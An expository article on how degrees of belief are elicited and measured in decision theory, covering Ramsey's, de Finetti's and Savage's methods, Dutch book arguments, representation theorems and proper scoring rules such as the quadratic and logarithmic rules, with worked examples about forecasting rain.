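# Beliefs as elicited probabilities in decision theory: what measuring a belief tells us about people and AI systems

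## Why can a belief not be observed directly?

Decision theory, a field shared by philosophy, economics and statistics, studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what will result. The standard theory describes an agent by her desires, which determine how good or bad each possible result would be for her, and her beliefs about which results are likely. These beliefs come in degrees. A degree of belief, also called a credence or subjective probability, is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how strongly someone believes a proposition. A credence of 1 means certainty that the proposition is true, 0 means certainty that it is false, and most beliefs about the future fall in between.

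An investigator cannot directly observe the probability a person assigns to a claim, and so has to ask the person, offer bets, or watch what the person chooses. Any such procedure is called an elicitation, and the number it produces is an elicited probability. Psychologists have elicited probabilities from people for decades, and researchers now elicit them from language models, the AI systems that generate text. There is still disagreement about how the elicited number relates to the belief, and about whether any belief exists apart from the number.

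### A forecast of rain

Suppose Ana says on Monday evening that rain tomorrow is 70 per cent likely. Her remark is about an event, which in decision theory means something that either happens or does not. "Rain" is a little vague for that purpose. The National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* defines the event as at least 0.01 inch of liquid (or melted snow or ice) at a given point within a stated period of 1 to 12 hours, so a shower over the next suburb does not count. If Ana means a thoroughly wet day and her listener means a hundredth of an inch on his own roof, they can agree on "70 per cent" and still expect different weather.

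Suppose they have settled on the Weather Service's event, and Tuesday stays dry. This hardly shows that Ana was wrong about the weather, since she left a 30 per cent chance of a dry day. But she could still have misreported her own opinion. Perhaps she was nearly certain of rain and said 70 because she did not want to look foolish, or perhaps she had no view and repeated a figure from the radio. Rain on Tuesday would not have made her report of her opinion any more accurate. A rain gauge can settle whether the event happened, but it is much less clear what would settle whether Ana believed to degree 0.7 that it would.

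### What the number does in a choice

One reason to think that there is something for the number to describe is the part it plays in decisions. Take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, with Ana's 0.7 in place of the original 0.6. She is going for a long walk and can take her umbrella or leave it at home. A utility is a number for how much she prefers an outcome. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry has utility 5 for her, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with her hands free has 10. To find the expected utility of an act, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

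Taking the umbrella: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5

Leaving it: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3

Ana maximises expected utility, and her degree of belief in rain is p. Taking an umbrella is worth 5 to her whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Leaving it therefore has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − p), which exceeds 5 only if p is below 0.5. Even if a neighbour knows these utilities, seeing Ana take the umbrella tells him only that p is at least 0.5, because she would take it whether p were 0.51 or 0.99.

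In practice, the neighbour does not know Ana's utilities either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reworks the example with utilities of 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking free and dry. The three outcomes keep the same order, but carrying the umbrella is now a third of the way from the worst outcome to the best instead of halfway, so the probability of rain at which the umbrella becomes worth taking rises from one half to two thirds. Someone who believes in rain to degree 0.6 takes the umbrella under the original utilities (an expected utility of 5 with it against 4 without) and leaves it under the new ones (4 against 4.4). If Ana goes out without it, she may doubt that it will rain, or she may not much mind getting wet. Her choice depends on both her beliefs and her desires, so the neighbour cannot infer her belief from that choice alone.

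The formula also works if the 0.7 is an objective chance rather than a belief. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used objective chances in 1944. Reading the number as Ana's opinion requires an additional assumption.

### Why Ana cannot simply look

When someone says that an event is "70 per cent" likely, her answer depends on more than her belief. It also depends on how the question is worded, on the scale, where people favour round numbers, and on her own habits of answering. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, found one such habit. The people in his forecasting study tended to answer 0.5 when they felt they knew little about the event, and how much they thought they knew had very little to do with how well their forecasts fitted what happened. An answer of 0.5 might therefore come from someone who has weighed the evidence and found it balanced, or from someone who has no idea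 and picks the middle of the scale. Having no idea may be the same as believing to degree 0.5, but we can't tell from the answers alone.

Whether Ana could check her answer by looking inward depends on what she would be looking for. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that force and vividness distinguish a belief from something merely imagined. If that were right, the strength of a belief would be the strength of a feeling, and Ana would be the best authority on how strongly she believes something.

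Frank Ramsey argued against the view that the strength of a belief is the intensity of a feeling in "Truth and Probability", an essay written in 1926 and published after his death. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, follows the argument closely. Ramsey thought it would be awkward to attach numbers to the intensities of feelings, but his main objection was that the view doesn't match experience. The beliefs we hold most strongly often come with practically no feeling, for "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". When Ana gets out of bed, she relies entirely on the floor being there, and she feels nothing about it. A nervous flyer may have a vivid sense that the plane will crash and board it anyway.

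Ramsey added that even if people could measure a feeling of belief by introspection, the measurement would give the wrong scale. He thought feelings could only be measured in units of the smallest difference a person can notice. The step from a belief of 1/3 to one of 1/2 is the same size, in probability, as the step from 2/3 to 5/6, but there is no obvious reason why both steps should contain the same number of just noticeable differences in feeling. A belief of degree 1/3 does have a clear connection with action, since it goes with a willingness to bet at odds of 2 to 1. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it", and he built a method for measuring it from a person's preferences among gambles.

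The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also argues against treating degrees of belief as intensities of feeling, using the rules of probability. One of those rules gives every logically necessary proposition probability 1. If degrees of belief were intensities of feeling, a rational person would have to feel the greatest possible conviction whenever she considered a logical truth, however dull or complicated, and it is hard to see why rationality should require that. It would be just as puzzling why the feeling should respond to evidence, or guide choices in the way that expected utility requires.

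Suppes thinks Ramsey dismissed feelings too quickly. In 1921 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had published a theory for measuring sensations, such as the loudness of a sound, that allowed for thresholds of perception, and Ramsey did not mention it. This is a fair objection to Ramsey's remark on units. It is a weaker objection to his observation about things taken for granted, because a better scale for feelings doesn't help when there is hardly any feeling to measure. Anyone who constructed a scale of conviction would also have to show that it corresponds to what people are prepared to act on.

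Suppes's other objection is more fundamental and concerns Ramsey's comparison of belief with electricity, whose effects nineteenth-century physicists studied without knowing what an electric current was. Suppes replies that James Clerk Maxwell, who worked this way, regarded the ignorance as a gap in the theory and hoped that somebody would fill it. If we know beliefs only by their effects, they remain an unknown cause, and we still can't explain how to tell a belief from a passing fancy, which was Hume's original problem.

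Philosophers who accept degrees of belief disagree about what they are. Some think they are judgments a person makes on the spot about how probable something is, and others think they are the felt intensity of confidence. Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, holds that they are implicit attitudes, which can affect a person's thinking even when she is unaware of them and cannot find them by introspection. If he is right, Ana could sincerely say 70 per cent and be wrong about her own degree of belief.

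Belief is like other measured quantities in this respect. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that there are no little numbers inside a lump of iron. We know about mass because heavier things behave differently, for instance on a balance, and whether we write 2 (kilograms) or 2,000 (grams) is a convention. Even length can't always be judged by eye. Elliott describes a row of objects, each longer than the one before by an amount too small to notice. Every neighbouring pair looks equal, yet the last object is plainly longer than the first, so "is the same length" can't mean "looks the same length". Ramsey had said much the same about equality in physics, and asked for psychology to have the same licence. That seems reasonable, though physicists can check a balance against other instruments and a well-tested theory, and it is harder to say how far anyone can do that for beliefs.

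### Accurate, coherent, faithful

Arguments about forecasts like Ana's often confuse three questions. The first is whether her beliefs are accurate, meaning that they fit what happens. Judging this takes a long record, because a single Tuesday provides little evidence. If it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance, and likewise for her other figures, she is well calibrated. The second is whether her beliefs are coherent, meaning that they agree with each other under the rules of probability. If she puts rain at 0.7 and no rain at 0.4, the two add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so her figures are incoherent whether or not it rains. The third is whether her report is faithful, meaning that the number she gives matches how strongly she believes it will rain.

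Yates notes that a set of forecasts can be coherent, obeying every rule of probability, and still be worthless as a guide to events. (Perfectly accurate forecasts, which give 1 to everything that occurs and 0 to everything that does not, are automatically coherent.) Accurate forecasts are also not necessarily faithful to what the forecaster believes. Suppose it rains on one day in five in Ana's town, and every evening she announces a 20 per cent chance of rain. Her calibration is perfect, but on some evenings she sees black clouds and is privately almost sure it will rain, which no one could tell from her record.

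Coherence is the easiest of the three to check, since an outsider needs only the numbers. But when Ana says 0.7 and 0.4, he can't tell from the numbers alone whether her beliefs are incoherent or she misreported one of them.

Weather forecasters encountered the problem of faithfulness in their own work. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished the match between a forecaster's judgment and her forecast from the match between the forecast and the weather, and both of these from the benefit to people who use the forecast. He called the match with judgment "consistency", an unfortunate name because Yates and many others use "internal consistency" for coherence. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, assessed 590 days of high-temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City and described in detail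 how far the forecasts had missed. For example, the local office's human forecasters came within 5 degrees Fahrenheit on 87 per cent of the days. Brooks and Doswell could not assess Murphy's consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' own judgments, which they remarked is the usual situation. Consistency is the only one of Murphy's three kinds of goodness that is wholly within the forecaster's control, but other people can hardly verify it.

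### Three answers

Brooks and Doswell assumed that the forecasts were based on judgments they could not observe. Whether they were right depends on what a belief is.

According to operationalism, a concept means only the procedure used to measure it. On this view, Ana's degree of belief is whatever number the chosen elicitation method gives, and there is no further fact that could make that number accurate or inaccurate. If a bet gives 0.7 and a questionnaire gives 0.8, the two procedures have measured different things that share a name.

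Many people would say instead that the belief is a state of Ana herself and that elicitation measures it, accurately or not. Psychologists call such a quantity a construct. They can't observe it directly, so they infer it from measurements with the help of a theory, as they do with intelligence. On this view, 0.7 can misstate Ana's belief even if she repeats it every time someone asks.

Interpretationism is the view that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of her behaviour. On this view, a belief is a useful description of what she does. Suppose Ana says the chance of rain is 70 per cent, but she cancels the picnic, brings in the washing and turns down a bet at generous odds that it will stay dry. A figure of 95 per cent may describe her behaviour better, and that would be enough to make her report of her own belief wrong.

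Philosophers still argue over these answers, and Ramsey himself changed his reading of his theory. In 1926 he was looking for a purely psychological method of measuring belief. Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

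## How can choices be turned into probabilities?

When Ana takes her umbrella, her neighbour learns little about her beliefs, because the choice also depends on her desires. He would learn more if he could design the choices she faces. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage each worked out a way to do this, and they differ mainly in how they stop her desires from distorting the result.

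The obvious way to turn a choice into a probability is to offer a bet. Ramsey called betting the old-established way of measuring a belief and, as Suppes reports, thought it "fundamentally sound" but inexact and not general enough. One of his worries was the diminishing marginal utility of money, meaning that an extra £50 usually matters more to someone with nothing than to someone who already has £50. Suppose the value to Ana of winning a sum is its square root, so that £100 is worth 10 to her and £25 is worth 5. The neighbour gives her a ticket that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. She believes in rain to degree 0.7, so the ticket has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and she would swap it for £49, since the square root of 49 is also 7. If he takes 49/100 as her probability of rain, he will wrongly conclude that she thinks a dry day slightly more likely than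 a wet one.

### Ramsey: values first, then beliefs

Ramsey assumed that people maximise expected utility, though he didn't think this was exactly true. He compared the theory to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although it turned out to be false.

If we already know what someone wants, this theory lets us work out a belief from an everyday choice. Ramsey's example was a traveller on an unfamiliar road who can go out of his way to ask for directions. Suppose that reaching the right town is worth 100 to him and reaching the wrong one 20, and that the longest detour he would make to ask would lower either value by 16. If he is on the wrong road, asking saves him from a loss of 80. He is only just willing to make that detour, so 16 must equal 80 times his degree of belief that he is on the wrong road. That belief is therefore 0.2, and his belief that he is on the right road is 0.8.

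But we usually don't know the utilities, and to measure Ana's with gambles, the neighbour must already know a probability. Ramsey avoided this circularity by noticing that one degree of belief, one half, can be identified from choices without knowing the utilities.

The neighbour is about to toss a coin. He offers Ana £100 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, or else nothing for heads and £100 for tails. She would rather have £100 than nothing, but she doesn't care which of the two gambles she gets. Write h for her degree of belief in heads and u for utility. Her indifference means that

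h × u(£100) + (1 − h) × u(£0) = h × u(£0) + (1 − h) × u(£100)

and since the two utilities differ, this can only hold if h is 1/2. The neighbour only had to know that she wants the £100, and could leave open how much.

This works only if she doesn't care about the coin for its own sake. Ramsey called a proposition ethically neutral for a person if two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are always equally good for her. "Ethically" here has nothing to do with morality. Whether her brother has passed his exam would be a poor substitute for the coin, because £100 might mean more to her on a day of bad news. Suppes remarks that Ramsey never argued at any length that such propositions exist; he made their existence his first axiom. They may not be necessary, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a theorem designed to do without them.

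The neighbour can use the coin to find sums that lie halfway in value between other sums. He asks Ana how much cash would be as good as £100 on heads, and she says £25. So £25 is halfway in value between £0 and £100. The end points of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so he can put £0 at 0 and £100 at 100, which puts £25 at 50. Then he repeats the question for the smaller intervals. She places £6.25 halfway between £0 and £25, and £56.25 halfway between £25 and £100, so these sums go at 25 and 75. By continuing to halve the intervals, he can place any sum as precisely as their patience allows.

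Ramsey's version is more general than this, since it compares one coin gamble with another and so involves four outcomes, a, b, c and d:

½u(a) + ½u(b) = ½u(c) + ½u(d) exactly when u(a) − u(d) = u(c) − u(b)

Her indifference between two coin gambles therefore shows that two differences in value are equal. The neighbour can use these differences as equal units, which he needs for any scale that does more than rank things.

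Now he can return to the ticket on rain, which she would swap for £49. On the scale he has built, £47.27 is at 68.75 and £51.66 is at 71.875, and further halving puts £49 at 70. Ramsey defined her degree of belief in rain as

(value of the gamble − value of the worse outcome) / (value of the better outcome − value of the worse outcome)

which is (70 − 0) / (100 − 0), or 0.7. So £49 is 49 per cent of the money but 70 per cent of the way up her scale of value.

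The ratio comes from solving the expected utility formula for the probability. Ramsey assumed that Ana's degrees of belief in rain and in no rain add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out. He also required the ratio to be the same for every choice of prizes. The neighbour can check this with a ticket that pays £100 if it rains and £25 if it doesn't. If Ana's degree of belief is 0.7, she should place the ticket at 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85 on the scale, the same as £72.25, and the ratio is (85 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.7 again. If she names a very different sum, no single number describes how the chance of rain enters into her gambles, so the method can't assign her a degree of belief.

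The connection between the laws of probability and the laws of preference is looser than Ramsey claimed. He argued that anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability would also break laws of preference, for instance by preferring a to b and b to c but not a to c. But the conditions in Elliott's modern version of Ramsey's theorem, which covers a finite number of propositions, guarantee only that a proposition and its negation get numbers adding up to 1. The method measures each pair more or less separately, so it could show that someone believes to degree 0.3 that the first rain will fall before noon, to degree 0.3 that it will fall later, and to degree 0.7 that it will rain at all, even though the first two numbers should add up to the third. Elliott counts this as an advantage, because real people probably do have beliefs that fail to fit together, and a method of measurement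 should be able to detect this.

### De Finetti: the fair price of a bet

De Finetti, an Italian mathematician who developed his theory independently of Ramsey, used prices directly, without a scale of values. Ana's probability for rain is the price in pounds at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. She has to name this price before she knows whether she will be buying or selling. If her real probability is 0.70 and she names £0.80, she may have to buy a ticket for more than she thinks it is worth, and if she names £0.60, she may have to sell one for less.

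The same idea covers quantities as well as events. Ana could name a fair price for a contract that pays £1 for every millimetre of rain tomorrow, and that price would be her expectation of the rainfall. According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti took expectation as the basic notion and obtained probability as the special case in which the quantity can only be 1 or 0.

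De Finetti thought that a notion with practical significance needs an operational definition, meaning "a definition based on a criterion which allows us to measure it". He took the idea from physics. Einstein had argued that calling two distant events simultaneous means nothing until someone specifies how to check, and the physicist Percy Bridgman later turned this approach into operationalism. Many philosophers have taken de Finetti to mean that a belief is nothing more than a disposition to bet, though Berkovitz argues that he only wanted a way to measure it. Because a bet has to be settled, de Finetti assigned probabilities only to events that someone could verify.

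Ana's £49 shows what can go wrong with prices. In 1937 de Finetti called it "trivial and obvious" that betting reveals a person's probability, but he later worried that the value of money doesn't rise in proportion to the amount, and that a bettor facing a clever opponent has a reason to hide her opinion. He came to prefer asking people to report a probability and penalising them according to the outcome.

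The usual way to limit the effect of ordinary caution about money is to keep the stakes small compared with what the person owns. Suppose the square root applies to Ana's whole wealth of £10,000, not just to her winnings. The ticket for £100 is then worth about £69.95 to her, and a ticket for £1 is worth almost exactly 70 pence. Small stakes don't help if she enjoys gambling or disapproves of it, and if they are very small she may not bother to think about the price.

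### The sure loss

Ben will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. If someone sells him both, he spends 1.20 and gets back 1 whatever the weather, so he is certain to lose 0.20. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

If Ben had priced the two tickets too low, say at 0.40 and 0.45, the bookmaker would have bought both from him. Ben would have taken in 0.85 and had to pay out 1. So he is safe only if the two prices add up to exactly 1. A similar argument supports the rule that the probability of one or other of two mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose Ben's prices are 0.30 for the day's first rain falling before noon, 0.20 for its falling later, and 0.60 for rain at any time that day. The bookmaker sells him the last ticket for 0.60 and buys the other two from him for 0.50 in total.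 Ben loses 0.10 whether or not it rains, because he collects 1 and pays out 1 if it does, and no ticket pays if it doesn't.

De Finetti called a person's prices coherent if nobody can use them to guarantee that person a loss, and he proved that coherent prices must obey the rules of probability. The converse is also true, so obeying the rules is enough to prevent a guaranteed loss. If Ana's prices obey the rules and she pays 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, then by her own probabilities she has a 0.7 chance of gaining 0.30 and a 0.3 chance of losing 0.70. Her expected gain is 0.21 − 0.21 = 0. Every bet at her prices has an expected gain of zero, so any finite collection of them does too. A collection that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected gain, so no such collection exists.

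It is less clear what Ben's loss has to do with his beliefs, since he may never meet a bookmaker and can decline to bet if he does. A common answer is that the loss is only a symptom of inconsistency. Two tickets that together pay exactly 1 are equivalent to having 1 for certain, but Ben values them at 1.20. He values the same thing differently depending on how someone presents it, which is a fault even if nobody exploits it. This is close to Ramsey's view that the laws of probability are laws of consistency.

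That answer assumes that the value of two bets together is the sum of their separate values, which can fail when the stakes are large. The Ana who values winnings at their square root would swap a £100 ticket on rain for £49, and a £100 ticket on no rain for £9, because 0.3 × 10 = 3 and 3 squared is 9. Together the tickets are worth a certain £100, so anyone who bought both at those prices would make £42 from her. Yet her degrees of belief, 0.7 and 0.3, are coherent. She wouldn't actually sell both tickets at those prices, either. If she already held both, she would want about £37 for the one on no rain, since selling it would turn a certainty into a gamble. Her prices for single bets don't add up to £100 because of how she values money. A sure loss is evidence of incoherent beliefs only where the values of bets do add up, as they very nearly do for small stakes.

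Others object that the argument gives Ben a practical reason to change his prices but no reason to think his opinions are faulty as opinions. Berkovitz replies that this begs the question against de Finetti, who saw probabilities as instruments for coping with uncertainty and so would count a defect in the instrument as a defect in the opinion. This is a good defence of de Finetti, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks beliefs should be judged first by how well they match the truth.

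If Ben priced rain in a desert at 0.99 and no rain at 0.01, his prices would be coherent, so no set of bets could guarantee him a loss. According to Berkovitz, de Finetti also expected people to reach their probabilities by careful reasoning from all the information they have, so the critics who often complain that he permits any coherent opinion misread him. But people's bets don't show whether they have reasoned this way.

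### Savage: which event would you rather bet on?

Savage, an American statistician, published his theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. He started from preferences between acts, with no prices or other numbers, and described an act by what it would bring about in each possible state of the world. Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, illustrates such acts with a bread distributor who must place his order the evening before. Grocers buy less bread on rainy days, so his profit depends on the weather:

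| Order | Profit if it rains | Profit if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 700 loaves | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| 800 loaves | $19.00 | $24.00 |
| 900 loaves | $17.00 | $26.50 |

If he cares only about profit and values each dollar equally, he does best to order 900 loaves when his probability of rain is below about 0.56, 700 when it is above 0.60, and 800 in between. We can therefore infer his probability quite precisely from an order for 800 loaves, but an order for 700 is consistent with any probability from 0.60 to 1. Both inferences depend on the assumption that dollars measure what he wants.

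To avoid that assumption, Savage compared two events using the same prize. The neighbour asks Ana whether she would rather receive £100 if it rains tomorrow or if his coin lands heads. She chooses rain. Both options pay £100 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so it seems she can only have chosen rain because she thinks it more probable. He doesn't have to know how much she values £100 or how cautious she is with money.

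This gives him a ranking of events, and he can get a number for rain by comparing it with events whose probabilities differ by small steps. Ten tosses of the coin can produce 1,024 sequences, all equally probable in Ana's view. The neighbour lists some of these sequences and lets her choose between winning the prize if it rains and winning it if the tosses produce a sequence on the list. With 716 sequences on the list she prefers to bet on rain, and with 717 she prefers the coin. Her probability for rain is therefore between 716/1,024 and 717/1,024, or between 0.699 and 0.701.

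None of this works if her choices are erratic. Savage set out what he needed in seven axioms, which in words are roughly these:

1. Ana can compare any two acts, and if she likes one at least as well as a second, and the second at least as well as a third, she likes the first at least as well as the third.
2. If two acts have the same results in some of the states, her preference between them depends only on the other states.
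3. If she prefers one result to another, she also prefers to get it in any particular event, unless she regards that event as impossible.
4. If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she makes the same choice whatever the prize, provided that she wants it.
5. There are at least two results that she doesn't value equally.
6. If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the possible states into pieces so small that changing the result of either act in any one piece would not reverse her preference.
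7. If she finds one act at least as good as every result that another act might have, she finds it at least as good as the other act. (This is needed only for acts with infinitely many possible results.)

The fourth axiom allows the neighbour to treat her choice as evidence about probability. Suppose Ben thinks rain less likely than heads. He would stake a £10 prize on heads but an umbrella on rain, because that is when he can use it. An umbrella is better than nothing in any weather, so he respects the third axiom, but he breaks the fourth because the neighbour would infer opposite rankings from the two prizes. Savage avoided this problem by describing results more fully. The umbrella gives Ben a dry walk home if it rains and an extra thing to carry if it doesn't, so it isn't the same prize in both cases. That seems right for umbrellas. But if Ben staked £10 on heads and £10,000 on rain,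 and a fuller description of the money didn't explain the difference, he would have no single ranking of the two events.

Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy all seven axioms, there is exactly one way to assign probabilities to events so that, with a suitable utility for each result, they always prefer the act with the higher expected utility. The utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, report that people consider this result "the crowning glory of decision theory". In an earlier article, they explain that it was new because it showed how to measure unknown probabilities by observing choices. The economist Frank Knight had distinguished these from known probabilities, like those of dice, in 1921, and thought they could not be measured.

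### What a representation theorem proves

Savage's result is a representation theorem, a kind of theorem common in the theory of measurement. Length is an easier case than belief. We can compare rods by laying them side by side, and combine them by laying them end to end, without numbers. If the comparisons follow certain rules, we can give every rod a number so that longer rods get larger numbers and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their numbers. This is the existence part of the theorem. The uniqueness part is that these numbers are fixed except for the choice of unit. In Savage's theorem, preferences between acts take the place of comparisons between rods, and there is no choice of unit for the probabilities because certainty always gets 1.

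The theorem applies only to people whose preferences satisfy the axioms. It doesn't show that anyone's do, and some of the axioms have little to do with being reasonable. Suppes separates axioms of rationality, which a sensible person might be expected to follow, from structure axioms, which require the world or the list of options to be rich enough. He puts Savage's fifth and sixth axioms among the structure axioms. If the only events were rain and no rain, and Ana thought rain was more probable, a probability of rain of 0.51 would fit her ranking as well as 0.99. She could be perfectly rational and still have no unique probability. The sixth axiom rules this out by requiring an endless supply of finer events to compare.

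Savage defended the sixth axiom by supposing that the person has a coin she thinks is fair for any number of tosses. Suppes found this unrealistic. He imagined a patient choosing between major surgery, which might kill him, and living with a continuing disease. Thinking about long runs of coin tosses is unlikely to help the patient decide, and it would be odd to call him irrational for ignoring them. This objection is strong if the axioms are meant to describe a rational person, but it matters less if the aim is only to measure a belief, because the investigator can supply the coin.

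The structure axioms are hard to remove because a few simple rules about which events are more probable than others don't guarantee a numerical probability. De Finetti had hoped they would, but in 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg constructed a ranking that obeys all his rules and that no assignment of probabilities can match. In 1964 Dana Scott found conditions that do suffice when the number of states is finite, but they have to be checked on longer and longer lists of events as the number of states grows, and even then the probabilities needn't be unique. Suppes ran into this problem in his own unpublished experiments. Ten basic possibilities produce 1,024 events and more than half a million pairs to compare.

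Elliott warns that an impressive uniqueness result may reflect little more than how strong the assumed structural conditions are. The uniqueness also depends on the rule for combining beliefs with desires. Savage showed that only one set of probabilities fits Ana's choices if she maximises expected utility, but other numbers can fit the same choices under a different rule.

### Borrowing a roulette wheel

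Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a simpler method in 1963. They distinguished horse lotteries, where the prize depends on an event with no agreed probability (such as which horse wins), from roulette lotteries, where everyone knows the chances. In their theory, the outcome of an act in each state can be either a definite prize or a roulette lottery.

The neighbour can now replace the long lists of coin tosses with a wheel that has 100 equal slots. He asks Ana whether she would rather have £100 if it rains or £100 if the ball lands in one of the first 50 slots. She picks rain, so he adds slots until she no longer minds which she gets. This happens at 70 slots, so her probability of rain is 0.70. He can also use the wheel to measure her utilities, by the method von Neumann and Morgenstern had already developed for objective chances. Two states, rain and no rain, are enough because the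 wheel provides the fine divisions that Savage needed his sixth axiom to get.

Anscombe and Aumann had to assume more at the start. Ana must accept the stated chances as her own degrees of belief, and it mustn't matter to her whether the wheel is spun before or after the weather is known. De Finetti denied that objective probabilities exist, so for him the probability represented by the 70 slots would be just another of Ana's opinions, and the procedure would compare one belief with another. In practice that may not matter much, as long as she is more certain about the wheel than about the weather.

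### What the neighbour must know about Ana's desires

To use de Finetti's method, the neighbour must already know that each extra pound is worth the same to Ana over the range of the bet. If it isn't, he gets 0.49 from the £100 ticket and can't tell from that one answer that anything is wrong. With Ramsey's method, he doesn't need to know this beforehand, because he measures how she values money along the way. But he has to ask more questions, and errors carry over from one step to the next. If Ana hesitates over the first coin gamble and says £30 when she should have said £25, every later position on the scale is slightly off, and so is the ratio for rain.

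Savage's comparison requires the least information. The neighbour has to know only that she wants the £100, not how much she wants it, because the same prize is at stake on both sides. The same is true of the comparison between rain and the roulette wheel. This is probably the best method in practice if the stakes are large or people differ widely in how they feel about risk, though it still assumes that they maximise expected utility or something close to it.

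All of these methods assume that the prize is worth as much to Ana when it rains as when it doesn't. Ramsey's formula uses a single value for £100, and Elliott has to restrict the gambles in his version to keep that value constant. Savage's axioms don't guarantee this, even with the fourth included, and *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that his unique probability depends on it. Suppose £100 is worth 10 to Ana on a wet day and 14 on a dry one, when she can spend it at the fair. The ticket on rain still has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, but a sure £100 is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 14 = 11.2. She will therefore be indifferent between the ticket and the wheel when 7/11.2 = 0.625 of the slots win, and the neighbour would write down 0.625 even though her probability of rain is 0.7.

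## How does a scoring rule elicit a probability?

Ramsey and Savage both needed a series of choices to arrive at one number, but with a scoring rule the neighbour needs only one answer. He asks Ana how likely it is to rain tomorrow, she writes down a number, and on Tuesday night he pays her an amount that depends on the number and the weather. The scoring rule is the formula for the payment, and she knows it before she answers. De Finetti came to prefer this kind of method to betting.

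Some formulas would give Ana a reason to lie. Suppose she reports a probability q of rain, and the neighbour pays her q pounds if it rains and 1 − q pounds if it stays dry, so she is paid the probability she gave to what happened. If she believes in rain to degree 0.7, she expects 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q pounds, which is highest when q is 1. She expects 70p if she claims to be certain of rain, but only 58p if she answers honestly. Anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not does best to report 1, so the neighbour learns only which side of one half Ana's probability is on.

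This payment is 1 minus the absolute error, which is the distance between the report and the truth (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives another example of how badly this measure works. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person who gives each colour a probability of 0 has a total error of only 1, although she has ruled out every possible outcome.

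A scoring rule is proper if someone who maximises her expected score can never do better than to report the probability she holds. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Writing S(q, p) for the expected score of a report q when the belief is p, a proper rule satisfies

S(p, p) ≥ S(q, p) for every p and q

and for a strictly proper rule the two sides are equal only when q = p. If the neighbour paid Ana £1 for being on the right side of one half, the rule would be proper but not strictly proper. She would have no reason to lie, but she would also have no reason to say 0.7 instead of 0.51 or 0.99.

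### The quadratic rule

The best-known strictly proper rule comes from weather forecasting. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and in 1950 he proposed using the squared error. In the version that pays a reward, Ana gets 1 − (1 − q)² if it rains and 1 − q² if it doesn't. If her degree of belief in rain is 0.7, her options include these:

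| Report | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

To see that 0.7 beats every other report, and that the same holds for any belief p, we can multiply out the expected score:

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) depends only on Ana's belief. Her report affects only the last term, the squared distance between her report and her belief, which she makes zero by reporting p.

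Under the formula, a small lie also costs her little. If the top payment is £1, a report 0.2 away from her belief costs her 4p on average, and one 0.05 away costs a quarter of a penny. Switching to another rule doesn't help much. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, prove that any other proper rule with the same range of payments gives a weaker incentive than the quadratic rule near at least one belief.

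### The logarithmic rule

Under the logarithmic rule, Ana's score is ln q if it rains and ln(1 − q) if it stays dry. Both scores are never positive, so in practice the neighbour would add a fixed fee. Her expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. If her belief is 0.7, she expects −0.61 if she reports it honestly, −0.69 if she says 0.5 and −0.76 if she says 0.9. Those two lies lower her expected score equally under the quadratic rule, but under the logarithmic rule saying 0.9 lowers it more.

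If she says 0.99 and it stays dry, her score is about −4.6. If she says 0.999999, it is about −13.8, and if she says 1, the penalty is infinite. Nobody can collect an infinite penalty, so anyone who uses the rule for real payments has to cap the penalty, and Schlag and colleagues note that the capped rule is no longer strictly proper.

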